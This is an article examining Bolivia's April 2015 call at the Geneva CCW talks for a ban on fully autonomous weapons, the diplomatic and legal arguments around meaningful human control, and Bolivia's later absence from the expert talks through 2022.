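# Bolivia's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons

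## The proposed ban and the Geneva talks before April 2015

Bolivia is one of the states that have called for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its delegation took this position at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in April 2015. A fully autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is close to that of Human Rights Watch (2015), which helped found the campaign for a ban. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and campaigners often say "killer robots". Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition because, as Crootof (2015) points out in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, a human operator determines which targets they engage.

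Much of the diplomatic argument concerns a second term, meaningful human control, the standard that a person must have real control over the choice of target and the decision to attack. States disagree on what the standard requires, for instance whether a person must approve each target or whether a commander may set an area and a time limit and leave the rest to the machine. In *Report on Activities*, a record of the April 2015 meeting, campaign coordinator Wareham (2015) counted 18 states that showed interest in the concept during the opening debate. France called it "too vague". The United States referred instead to its own policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

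Campaigners treat a rule requiring human control and a ban on fully autonomous weapons as the same thing. Wareham describes the first as a positive obligation and the second as a negative obligation with the same result, and Goose, in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting*, calls the two "identical". Governments have treated them differently. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch's survey of 97 countries, reports that Bulgaria and the Czech Republic insist that a human must make the final decision to kill but do not support a new treaty. A statement in favour of human control is therefore weaker evidence that a state supports a ban than an explicit call for one.

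### How the convention makes rules

The campaign wants a preemptive ban, meaning a treaty adopted before fully autonomous weapons are in general use that prohibits developing, producing and using them. States have mostly discussed the idea under the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), usually called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. Its rules on particular weapons are in attached protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols and can add others later. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025), from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists 128 parties.

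Article 8 sets out how to add a protocol. Any party may propose one, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties whether to hold a conference on it. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General convenes a conference open to all states. The conference may agree on a protocol, which enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it. States must adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention". Article 8 does not contain the word "consensus", but states had adopted the convention and its first three protocols by consensus, according to a treaty history on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The parties still decide by consensus.

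Consensus means that a proposal passes only if no state objects, so one party can block a protocol that 127 others want, even though it could simply decline to join. The same rule applies to smaller decisions, such as whether to hold another meeting and what that meeting may discuss. Human Rights Watch argues that consensus often produces agreements at the lowest common denominator. States can avoid the problem by negotiating elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Opponents cannot block a treaty made that way, but it does not bind them.

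### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW has produced one preemptive ban, the 1995 protocol on lasers designed to blind people. Doswald-Beck (1996) tells its history in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She was a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which pressed for the protocol. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the text, and most of the others thought such lasers were science fiction. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to establish what the weapons could do and whether existing law forbade them.

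By January 1995, when government experts held their last preparatory meeting, 25 countries supported a protocol. Only the United States declared its opposition. The upcoming review conference seemed likely to require consensus, so the United States could have blocked the protocol.

In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. An American rifle-mounted laser was due for manufacture the same year. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September the Department of Defense announced that it prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and that it supported negotiations. States adopted the protocol on 13 October. China welcomed the prohibition of an inhumane weapon "before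 it had actually been used". *Precedent for Preemption*, a November 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum for CCW delegates, quotes this remark.

The majority got its protocol because the one declared opponent changed its policy, but it had to accept weaker wording in return. Doswald-Beck reports that a few of the states most closely concerned settled the most disputed passages among themselves, and that many governments would have preferred stricter rules. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not their development or production. An earlier draft had included production in square brackets, which usually mark words not yet agreed. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons is modelled on this protocol but is wider.

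Crootof, a law professor, doubts that the model fits. Drawing on her own study of past weapons bans and one by Sean Watts, she lists twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed, and finds that only one of them, pressure from civil society, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. States that gave up blinding lasers knew what they were losing, and they kept lasers for aiming and temporary dazzling. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon, especially where people could not survive or react in time, and an inspector would struggle to detect it. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that autonomous weapons are a broader and more revolutionary class than blinding lasers, and argues that this makes a ban more urgent. That may be so, but it does not address Crootof's doubt about whether states would agree to a ban and keep to it.

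Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, while Crootof wrote in the same month that autonomous weapons were already in use. Their disagreement depends on what counts as "fully" autonomous. Armed forces had long operated defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles automatically, but states had not agreed on what separates these systems from fully autonomous weapons. Unless a treaty defines the difference, it is unclear whether a ban would be preemptive.

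### Expert meetings and General Assembly votes

The CCW talks on autonomous weapons began as informal meetings of experts. Invited specialists opened each session, delegations responded, and the chair wrote a report in a personal capacity for the parties' annual meeting. Campaigners wanted a formal Group of Governmental Experts instead. The CCW had used such groups for landmines, cluster munitions and other subjects, and one had prepared the draft on blinding lasers. Wareham expected such a group to be open to every interested state and to have its key documents translated into the official UN languages, which would help developing countries take part. The informal meetings also admitted states outside the convention, so the main gain would have been a mandate to work towards a result. Goose complained in November 2015 that the CCW gets little done "at the rate of one week per year". In 2016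 the parties agreed to formal talks. A Group of Governmental Experts can prepare a text, but states must still adopt it by consensus.

The UN General Assembly in New York, by contrast, can decide by majority vote. A draft resolution on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, in which every UN member has a seat. If the committee approves the draft, the same members vote on it again in the full Assembly, usually some weeks later. The CCW itself followed this procedure when the First Committee adopted a draft resolution on the new convention in November 1980 and the Assembly then adopted it as resolution 35/153. Italy mentions both steps in a declaration in the United Nations' record of the convention. No state has a veto at either stage, but a resolution of this kind is a recommendation, and a government that votes for it takes on no treaty obligation. A government can change its vote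 between the two stages or miss one of them, so a full account of its position needs both results.

### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Public debate about fully autonomous weapons was a few years old when Bolivia spoke. Goose, in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, dates its start to November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The same year, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, recommended a moratorium until states had agreed on new international law.

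The Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, debated the matter on 30 May 2013. Twenty states spoke that day, according to Wareham's list of first statements. Cuba warned of "a large and perpetual battlefield", and Brazil feared that lowering the human toll of conflict would make war seem trivial. Argentina spoke for the Group of Latin American and Caribbean Countries, to which Bolivia belongs. According to Human Rights Watch, the group's concerns included that these weapons could foster reprisals, retaliation and terrorism. The group had thus voiced alarm two years before Bolivia made a statement of its own. Its concerns did not amount to support for a ban, and Human Rights Watch dates Argentina's own call for a prohibition to December 2016.

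By the end of 2013, 44 states, not including Bolivia, had given a view on fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, and most of them supported further talks. That November, the CCW's parties took up the subject at their annual meeting. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic had written *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) for the meeting.

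The first informal meeting of experts took place in Geneva on 13–16 May 2014, with 87 states present. Wareham writes that the main common ground there was the need for meaningful human control over targeting and attack. Bolivia does not appear to have attended, since the only CCW meeting on the subject that Human Rights Watch records it attending up to 2019 was in 2015. In November 2014 the parties agreed, again by consensus, to hold a second, five-day meeting the following April, and Michael Biontino, a German ambassador, became its chair.

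Few states wanted an outright ban at that point. Wareham names Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan as existing supporters. Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States pointed instead to legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, in which a government checks whether a weapon it plans to acquire or use would break international law. Israel argued that careful use of autonomous weapons might even improve compliance with the laws of war.

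The case for relying on existing law is that its main rules already apply to any weapon. An attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a machine cannot meet those rules, its use is already unlawful, and if it can, a ban would forbid something lawful. Supporters of a ban reply that machines are unlikely to make such judgements reliably, and that governments reviewing their own weapons would reach different answers. Sweden made a similar argument about lasers in 1994, maintaining that a general principle was not enough to settle whether a new weapon was legal. India supported a laser protocol even though it believed that intentional blinding was already illegal, so a state can want a specific rule without thinking that the law has a gap.

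Another objection is moral, and would apply even to a machine that followed the rules perfectly. Campaigners connect it with the Martens clause, which appears in several treaties, including in the preamble to the CCW. The clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific treaty rule applies. Lawyers disagree on whether those phrases are a legal test in their own right or only a guide to reading other rules.

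### Bolivia's constitution and treaties

Voters approved Bolivia's present constitution, which commits the country to peace, in January 2009, well before this debate began. Article 10, as printed in the *Compendio Normativo* (2025) of Bolivia's Cámara de Diputados, begins "Bolivia es un Estado pacifista, que promueve la cultura de la paz" (Bolivia is a pacifist state that promotes the culture of peace). The article rejects wars of aggression as a way of settling disputes between states, bans foreign military bases from Bolivian territory and reserves the right of self-defence. A pacifist state in this sense can keep armed forces, and Bolivia's Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores uses the same phrase in *Situación de los Protocolos Adicionales a los Convenios de Ginebra de 1949*, a report on how the army, air force and navy apply the laws of war.

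Article 10 does not mention any kind of weapon. The government nevertheless listed it in 2017 among the measures that implement the cluster munitions treaty, as The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2018) notes. Human Rights Watch's entry on Bolivia's 2015 position does not refer to the constitution, so attributing that position to Article 10 would be a guess.

Bolivia joined the CCW on 21 September 2001, according to the UN's record, and the convention took effect for it six months later. It accepted the three original protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. The United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* record shows that it accepted the blinding-laser protocol on the same day, so Bolivia had already joined one preemptive weapons ban. It had ratified the Mine Ban Treaty in 1998.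 Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Bolivia* lists it as a member of all seven key treaties on weapons of mass destruction, though it did not ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons until 2019.

As a party to the CCW, Bolivia had the same formal rights in Geneva as the United States or Russia. It could propose a new protocol or block one by objecting. It made no statement on autonomous weapons in its own name until the last day of the April 2015 meeting.

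## April 2015: what Bolivia said in Geneva

The second meeting of experts ran from 13 to 17 April 2015. Wareham counted representatives of 90 countries, 76 of them parties to the CCW. *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (Morley, 2015) gives a total of 88 countries, and *Prohibiting autonomous weapons systems* (Minor, 2015) gives 89. The parties had asked the meeting only to discuss questions raised by the technology. Thirty invited speakers introduced sessions on technical matters, the characteristics of the weapons, international law, human rights and ethics, security, and transparency.

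Poorer countries played a small part in the discussions. Minor, who wrote for Article 36, a British group in the campaign, reported that delegates had noticed a serious shortage of delegations and statements from the global south, and that the convention had no sponsorship programme to help these countries bring experts. On the last day, China said that few developing countries were in the room, which made the majority view hard to know.

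Bolivia does not appear among the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, or in Wareham's notes on the sessions that followed. On Friday 17 April, 28 states gave their views on what to do next. None opposed further talks, and at least a dozen wanted a formal Group of Governmental Experts. After Biontino presented a draft report on the week, Bolivia made what Wareham calls "a late statement". It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the right to life should not be delegated to a machine and that international humanitarian law (the laws of war) and human rights law might not be sufficient to deal with the problems these weapons pose.

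India, Cuba, the United States and others then commented on the draft before the meeting closed. Wareham records no reply to Bolivia, but other delegations had made the same two arguments earlier in the week, and governments that opposed a ban had answered them.

### The record of the statement

No full text or recording of the statement appears to be publicly available. The meeting had no live webcast, and UNODA's archive of the week's statements has no entry for Bolivia. The archive also lacks the closing-day remarks of the United States, China and the United Kingdom, so Bolivia's absence from it means little. *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*, kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists Bolivia as the last state to speak on 17 April, after Mongolia and before the Red Cross. Wareham places the statement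 after those of the Red Cross and the campaigners. The list may group states ahead of organisations, which would explain the difference.

The statement's content is known from one sentence in Wareham's report of 4 June 2015 and a few words in the 2020 survey by Human Rights Watch, which quotes Bolivia as saying that the right to life "should not be delegated to a machine". These accounts are not independent, because Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch. Wareham compiled the report from statements posted online and notes that campaigners took in the room. On 23 April, six days after the meeting, Minor had already named Bolivia as a supporter of a ban. Morley, writing from outside the campaign, did not name Bolivia, but the article names four states only as examples of a "small group".

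Bolivia very likely asked for a ban, but everyone who recorded the request also wanted one. Their summaries leave out many details, including whether Bolivia meant to prohibit development as well as use, and whether it wanted a new CCW protocol or a separate treaty.

### Delegating the right to life

By delegating the right to life, Bolivia presumably meant delegating the decision to end a life. Many governments agreed that a machine should not make that decision. Acheson, in *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will, concluded that most delegations had rejected delegating matters of life and death to machines. Bolivia was unusual in concluding that fully autonomous weapons should be banned. Germany, for example, said it would not accept an autonomous system taking such a decision without any possibility of human intervention, but it asked for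 transparency measures rather than a ban.

Israel's delegation countered that autonomous weapons "will not actually be making decisions or exercising judgment by themselves", because people design, program and test them and then decide to employ them. The United States likewise preferred to speak of human judgment at every stage from development to use. On this view, a state that fields such a weapon does not delegate any decision to it. This is a fair correction to loose talk of machines choosing to kill, but it moves the human decision back to a time when nobody may know who the target will be. Whether Bolivia's objection holds depends on whether a decision to take a life has to concern a particular person or attack, or can be a general decision made in advance.

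Israel also argued that careful use of autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the laws of war. If these weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and the right to life would count against it. Canada made a similar point when it asked about "the dignity of those whose lives could be saved". Norway, Pakistan and others claimed the opposite, that machines would struggle to obey the law at all. Both claims were forecasts about weapons that most delegations thought did not yet exist. Evidence could eventually show which forecast was right, but it would not settle an objection of principle. The surviving summaries do not show whether Bolivia objected on principle.

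Greece accepted the moral unease about these weapons but asked what the legal basis for prohibiting them would be if they could fully comply with humanitarian law. It could think only of the Martens clause, and doubted that so general a principle could lead to binding rules. This is a serious question if a ban has to be derived from existing law, but states can also agree to a treaty simply because they think a weapon is wrong. Human Rights Watch said in the same session that military lawyers had called the bans on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unwise, and that states had adopted them anyway. It considered ethics far more important than humanitarian law on this issue.

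The Red Cross was more cautious and did not join the six campaign groups that called for a prohibition. In the title of its opening statement, ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), it raised the question of whether it is morally acceptable for a machine to make life and death decisions. By Friday it saw broad agreement that people must keep control over a weapon's critical functions, and it suggested using future talks to work out how to ensure this.

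*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic, makes a fuller legal version of Bolivia's argument. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, no one may be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". In policing, a killing is arbitrary unless force is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force is a last resort. The report argues that a machine would have trouble meeting each of these conditions. It could miss the tone of voice or facial expression that shows whether a threat is real, would lack the judgment to weigh how much force is justified, and could not talk a person into surrendering. A frightened person might also behave differently in front of a machine, which could then mistake fear for aggression.

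The argument is harder to make about war because, as the 2025 report explains, the humanitarian rules on distinction and proportionality can determine which killings in war are arbitrary. A weapon that followed those rules would therefore not obviously violate the right to life, which raises Greece's question again. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the covenant, recommended that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. Bolivia's reported words contain no such exception.

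Human Rights Watch relies on human dignity to rule out even a weapon that complied. It argues in the report that a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes, and that it reduces its target to data points however accurate it becomes. This argument is the closest to what Bolivia said. It is also stronger than the report's prediction that machines are unlikely ever to interpret people as well as a police officer can, because that prediction depends on technology that is still improving.

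### Whether existing law is enough

Bolivia also wanted a ban because it doubted that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The United Kingdom disagreed, saying there was "no reason to believe" that humanitarian law could not deal with an evolution in automation. Two of the three invited speakers on the subject, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, also thought existing law sufficient and rejected both a ban and a moratorium.

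The British delegation listed ten questions that targeting staff work through before they validate a target, and said that a robot able to answer them would need programming beyond current technology and "beyond even that envisaged for the future". It called the process "fundamentally based upon human judgment". If so, the law already keeps people in charge of targeting and a treaty would add nothing, provided that other armed forces ask the same questions and reach the same answers. A ban would have changed little for the United Kingdom, which said it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons.

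Britain's reply, as Wareham reports it, concerned armed conflict, but Bolivia's doubt extended to human rights law. Goose (2015) said in *Statement to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Side Event* that armed forces and police would "no doubt" use these weapons outside international armed conflicts, and believed that the CCW had never before discussed human rights law at such length. The U.S. delegation accepted part of this in its statement of 16 April, *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2015), acknowledging that human rights law would play a vital role where governments considered such weapons for law enforcement, border control or crowd control.

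The United States saw weapons reviews as the practical answer. American lawyers check whether the intended use of a new weapon would cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and whether an existing rule prohibits it. The delegation wanted states to agree in November on a document, perhaps a set of best practices or a political declaration, describing a review process for all weapons. It presented this as an interim step that would neither endorse autonomous weapons nor replace further talks. Morley reports that Michael Meier, who led the delegation, had urged the meeting to work on understanding the subject before deciding on outcomes.

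Several delegations found gaps in this approach. Brazil asked whether countries would end up with different benchmarks. India asked when a weapon that gradually gains autonomy becomes new enough to need a review. China asked why states had needed to negotiate the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if they already had a duty to review weapons. China's question is the most damaging, because those treaties show that states had not treated reviews as a substitute for specific prohibitions. Minor adds that governments do not open their review results to outside scrutiny, and that reviews consider only legal questions about armed conflict, so they cannot settle the moral question.

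Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross encouraged every state to carry out reviews but warned that states might apply the law inconsistently. The Red Cross said in its closing statement that national reviews were no substitute for considering "policy and other options" internationally. Human Rights Watch (2015) had gone further on the opening day, calling reviews and transparency "desirable – but clearly not nearly enough" and asking for a protocol banning the weapons outright.

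These objections give good support to Bolivia's doubt but less to its call for a ban, because states could also fill a gap in the law by regulating autonomous weapons. Colombia proposed something like this on the same day.

### Bolivia's place among the first supporters

Bolivia's rank among the states calling for a ban comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2016), published that March. The campaign put nine states in chronological order, with these dates:

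| Place | State | Date given for its call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pakistan | 30 May 2013 |
| 2 | Ecuador | 13 May 2014 |
| 3 | Egypt | 13 May 2014 |
| 4 | Holy See | 13 May 2014 |
| 5 | Cuba | 16 May 2014 |
| 6 | Ghana | 16 April 2015 |
| 7 | Bolivia | 17 April 2015 |
| 8 | State of Palestine | 13 November 2015 |
| 9 | Zimbabwe | 12 November 2015 |

Bolivia is seventh on this list. It is sixth among United Nations members, since the Holy See is only an observer, and second in South America after Ecuador.

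The dates make the ranking look more exact than it is. Palestine and Zimbabwe are in the wrong order, and Palestine's date conflicts with the campaign's earlier record. Wareham lists Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine as states that first supported a preemptive ban at the April meeting. Palestine had said on 15 April, two days before Bolivia spoke, that an international framework should prohibit the introduction of these weapons. If that statement counts as support for a ban, Bolivia drops to eighth, but it stays sixth among UN members because Palestine is also an observer.

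Ghana's place depends on how its statements are read. Its delegation said on 16 April that the weapons "must be proscribed before they are fully developed", which Wareham reasonably takes as support for a ban. The next day it spoke of a convention to regulate and proscribe the production of weapons that cannot meet the standards of humanitarian and human rights law. Such a convention could leave autonomous weapons that meet those standards legal. If Ghana is not counted, Bolivia moves up a place.

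Chile and Colombia also gave their first views on fully autonomous weapons that week, and the campaign lists them only as having spoken. Chile rejected letting a machine choose who lives or dies, and proposed a new CCW protocol on these weapons. Human Rights Watch dates Chile's call for a ban to April 2016. Colombia wanted multilateral regulation to keep weapons under human control at all times, so that no machine would make life or death decisions. Human Rights Watch dates Colombia's call for a treaty to April 2018.

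Their moral position in April 2015 was very close to Bolivia's. The campaign equated human control with a ban, so it might have listed Colombia for its proposal, but it evidently counted only explicit calls for prohibition. If it had also counted Chile's protocol, Chile, which spoke on 13 April, would come before Bolivia, and Bolivia would be the third South American country on the list.

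## 2015 to 2022: a listed supporter absent from the expert talks

In its August 2020 survey, which covered statements in the General Assembly as well as in Geneva, Human Rights Watch called Bolivia's 2015 statement "its first and only comment on killer robots to date". The survey also tracked attendance at eight CCW meetings on autonomous weapons: the informal meetings of 2014, 2015 and 2016, and five sessions of the Group of Governmental Experts between November 2017 and August 2019. Bolivia attended only the 2015 meeting, where it made its statement.

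Twenty parties to the convention, including Paraguay, attended none of the eight meetings, and another twenty attended at least once but never spoke. Bolivia's absence is more surprising because it had called for a ban that the talks might have produced.

UN records confirm that Bolivia was absent in 2018 and 2019. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists 84 parties that took part in April or August, and Bolivia is not among them. By then the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed 26 states as supporters of a ban. According to the UN report, all of them except Bolivia took part that year, including three that were not parties to the convention. Human Rights Watch also records Bolivia as absent, but it records Zimbabwe, which the UN report lists as a participant, as never attending a meeting, so its attendance data may contain mistakes.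 The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) has no Bolivian delegation either. For 2016 and 2017, the only evidence comes from Human Rights Watch.

### The sessions of 2020 to 2022

At the end of 2019 the parties agreed to hold four more weeks of talks over the next two years. The pandemic disrupted that schedule. Reaching Critical Will's *COVID-19* (2021), a running list of postponed meetings, includes the session planned for November 2020. In 2021 the group met three times in Geneva, according to UNODA. No participant list for 2020 or 2021 has been found, so Bolivia may have attended some of these sessions without speaking.

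There is no sign that Bolivia contributed to the talks. In 2020 the chair urged governments to send written comments while meetings were on hold. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes comments from Costa Rica, Cuba and Ecuador, but none from Bolivia. The ten sponsors of a joint working paper in 2021 included seven Latin American countries, but not Bolivia.

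The evidence for 2022 is firmer. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists 73 participating parties, including eight from South America, and Bolivia is again not among them. More of the states on the campaign's October 2019 list were absent this time, nine out of 30. Eleven states, seven of them Latin American, submitted a draft for a sixth CCW protocol that year, and Chile and Mexico submitted elements for a treaty. Bolivia joined neither submission. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2022 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* records at least eleven Latin American delegations speaking at the convention's annual meeting, but no Bolivian statement there has been found.

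### How Bolivia stayed on the campaign's list

Over the same years the campaign's list of supporters more than tripled in length.

| Edition | States | Added since the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 9 | |
| May 2017 | 19 | Algeria, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Venezuela |
| April 2018 | 26 | Austria, Brazil, China, Colombia, Djibouti, Iraq, Uganda |
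| October 2019 | 30 | El Salvador, Jordan, Morocco, Namibia |

No state dropped off the list between these editions. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots kept the date of each state's call from one edition to the next, so Bolivia stayed seventh without having to repeat its position. The 2019 list did not show that Bolivia had been silent for four years. Half of the 30 states were by then Latin American, so Bolivia had been early in taking a position that many of its neighbours later shared.

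The campaign was inconsistent about which countries it listed as supporters. Zambia first spoke on the same day as Bolivia. According to Human Rights Watch, Zambia said in April 2016 that "a ban must be on the table" and in November 2017 called for negotiations on a new treaty. Zambia had said more than Bolivia, and at more meetings, but the campaign did not list it. Colombia was added in April 2018, when it called for a treaty to retain meaningful human control.

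Bolivia's entry is good evidence that it called for a ban in 2015, but little evidence of how much it wanted to prohibit. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also counts China among the 30 countries, although China's call is much narrower than the campaign's own demand. The campaign added China in April 2018 with an asterisk and a note that its call concerned the use of fully autonomous weapons. By October 2019 the campaign had added to the note that China did not want to ban their development or production. A country could comply with such a rule while building and stockpiling the weapons, and might then abandon the rule in a war.

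Bolivia has no asterisk, which means only that the campaign knew of no limit on its support. This doesn't establish that Bolivia wanted the full ban on development, production and use. China attended every meeting and clarified its position, but there seems to be no record of anyone asking Bolivia to clarify its own.

### The Non-Aligned Movement's working paper

Bolivia did have a position on record with the expert group from 2018 onwards, as a member of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states. Venezuela, which then held the movement's presidency, submitted the working paper *General Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* in March 2018. Reaching Critical Will lists it as submitted on behalf of the movement "and Other States Parties" to the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quotes its central request for a binding treaty "stipulating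 prohibitions and regulations on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Venezuela submitted further papers for the movement in 2021 and 2022.

A total ban would outlaw every weapon that met the treaty's definition. An instrument of "prohibitions and regulations" could forbid some autonomous weapons and allow others under conditions, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. It might, for example, forbid weapons that find and attack people without human control, but let a warship keep an automatic defence against missiles if the crew limited where and when it could fire.

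How far this departs from Bolivia's request depends on which weapons the treaty would cover. If "lethal autonomous weapons systems" means only fully autonomous weapons, regulating some of them means permitting those, so the movement was asking for less than Bolivia had. If the term also includes weapons under partial human control, a treaty could ban every fully autonomous weapon and regulate the rest, and Bolivia could support it without giving anything up. States had not agreed on a definition in 2018, so the movement's phrase could be read either way.

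Campaigners tended to describe the paper in stronger terms than it used. In October 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted the paper's request for prohibitions and regulations, then wrote that the movement's members had "continued to call for a ban". Human Rights Watch also counted the movement among groups that had endorsed a ban. But the campaign did not add the members to its list, and it kept asking them for national statements.

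Both organisations were right not to treat the group's position as a national one. A joint paper creates no legal obligation, and a government can accept it without having given the subject much thought. Some governments explicitly adopt a group text. In the First Committee in 2018, for example, Laos said that it "aligns itself" with a statement Indonesia had made for the movement, according to a United Nations record of the debate. No evidence has come to light that Bolivia endorsed the movement's position on autonomous weapons in this way during these years. More than two years after the working paper, Human Rights Watch still described the 2015 statement as Bolivia's only comment. It also wrote that Bangladesh, another member of the movement, had never given a view on a ban treaty.

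Group positions explain the large gap between two published totals. In July 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a preemptive ban and more than 100 in favour of some legally binding instrument. According to the campaign, only 85 states had given a view of their own by April 2018, so the higher figure must include states counted only because they belonged to a group. Bolivia is in both totals, and is among the 26 because it stated its own support for a ban.

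The movement's formula was close to the approach the debate was moving towards. In *CCW Group of Governmental Experts August 2021 meeting analysis*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Moyes (2021) said that the discussion had settled around a combination of prohibitions and regulations. Bolivia had called for a ban before this idea took hold, and there is no sign that it told the expert group which approach it now preferred.

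### The proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile

The Non-Aligned Movement had described the kind of treaty it wanted. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile made a more practical proposal, asking the CCW's parties to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would ensure meaningful human control over a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection and attack of targets. UNODA lists their paper as a "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate".

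All three governments were on the campaign's list, but their proposal did not use the language of a total ban. It set out what people must do and left negotiators to work out which weapons would become illegal as a result. This approach could attract governments that insisted on human control but disliked the word "ban". The three governments were also on record as sponsors, and each would have to defend the proposal. Bolivia did not sponsor it and was not at the August session to speak in favour.

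The proposal did not get the consensus it needed. Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents, and both were still calling treaty negotiations "premature" in August 2019. The parties agreed instead to discuss a "normative and operational framework", which could cover a treaty or something much weaker. The last session of 2021 also ended without agreement on a way forward, although most states wanted to negotiate a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021).

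Bolivia's presence would probably not have changed any of this. Under the consensus rule, another supporter cannot override an opponent, so a supporter loses much less by being absent than an opponent would. It still loses the chance to influence the text and make the majority more visible.

### Possible reasons for the absence

No Bolivian explanation for the absence has been found, so any account of the reasons is inference. Shortages of money and staff are obvious possible reasons. The expert group met for ten days in 2018 and seven in 2019, and following its debates required legal, military and technical knowledge. Campaigners had complained in 2015 that few developing countries could bring experts to Geneva. The parties' mandate for the 2018 talks called for the widest possible participation and referred to a CCW Sponsorship Programme, but it is unclear whether Bolivia ever sought help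 from the programme.

Cost probably doesn't fully explain Bolivia's absence, because a government could take part cheaply. Djibouti's delegation in 2019 consisted of its ambassador in Geneva, and Guatemala sent two diplomats from its mission there. In 2020, governments could submit written comments without travelling. Bolivia also attended a Mine Ban Treaty meeting in Geneva in November 2018, according to The Monitor, although its delegation made no statement.

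Bolivia's record on cluster munitions suggests that it habitually stayed away from such meetings. It signed the treaty banning them in December 2008 and ratified it in 2013, but as of July 2018 it had never attended a meeting of the convention. It submitted its first transparency report in November 2017, more than three and a half years late. Yet it voted for General Assembly resolutions promoting the treaty in 2015, 2016 and 2017. Its absence from the convention's meetings is therefore poor evidence that it had changed its mind about cluster munitions, and the same is true of its absence from the talks on autonomous weapons. Zambia also missed all four expert sessions in 2018 and 2019, only months after calling for a treaty.

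The comparison is limited because Bolivia did take part in several of the meetings that produced the cluster munitions treaty, including the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. The expert group never got beyond discussion in these years. Bolivia may be more likely to attend when states are writing a treaty than when they are discussing whether to write one, though one case is not enough to establish this.

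Bolivia may also have focused on weapons that were already killing civilians. In 2018, when it missed both expert sessions in Geneva, it spoke in the UN Security Council about the lasting danger of explosive weapons to civilians, according to the International Network on Explosive Weapons. Low priority and a small diplomatic staff fit the evidence better than a change of policy, since they would also explain the late report and missed meetings on cluster munitions, which Bolivia had already agreed to ban.

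## 2023 to 2026: regional declarations and General Assembly votes

From 2023, a government could support a treaty on autonomous weapons without attending the expert talks in Geneva. Latin American governments issued joint declarations on the subject, and the General Assembly began voting on it every year.

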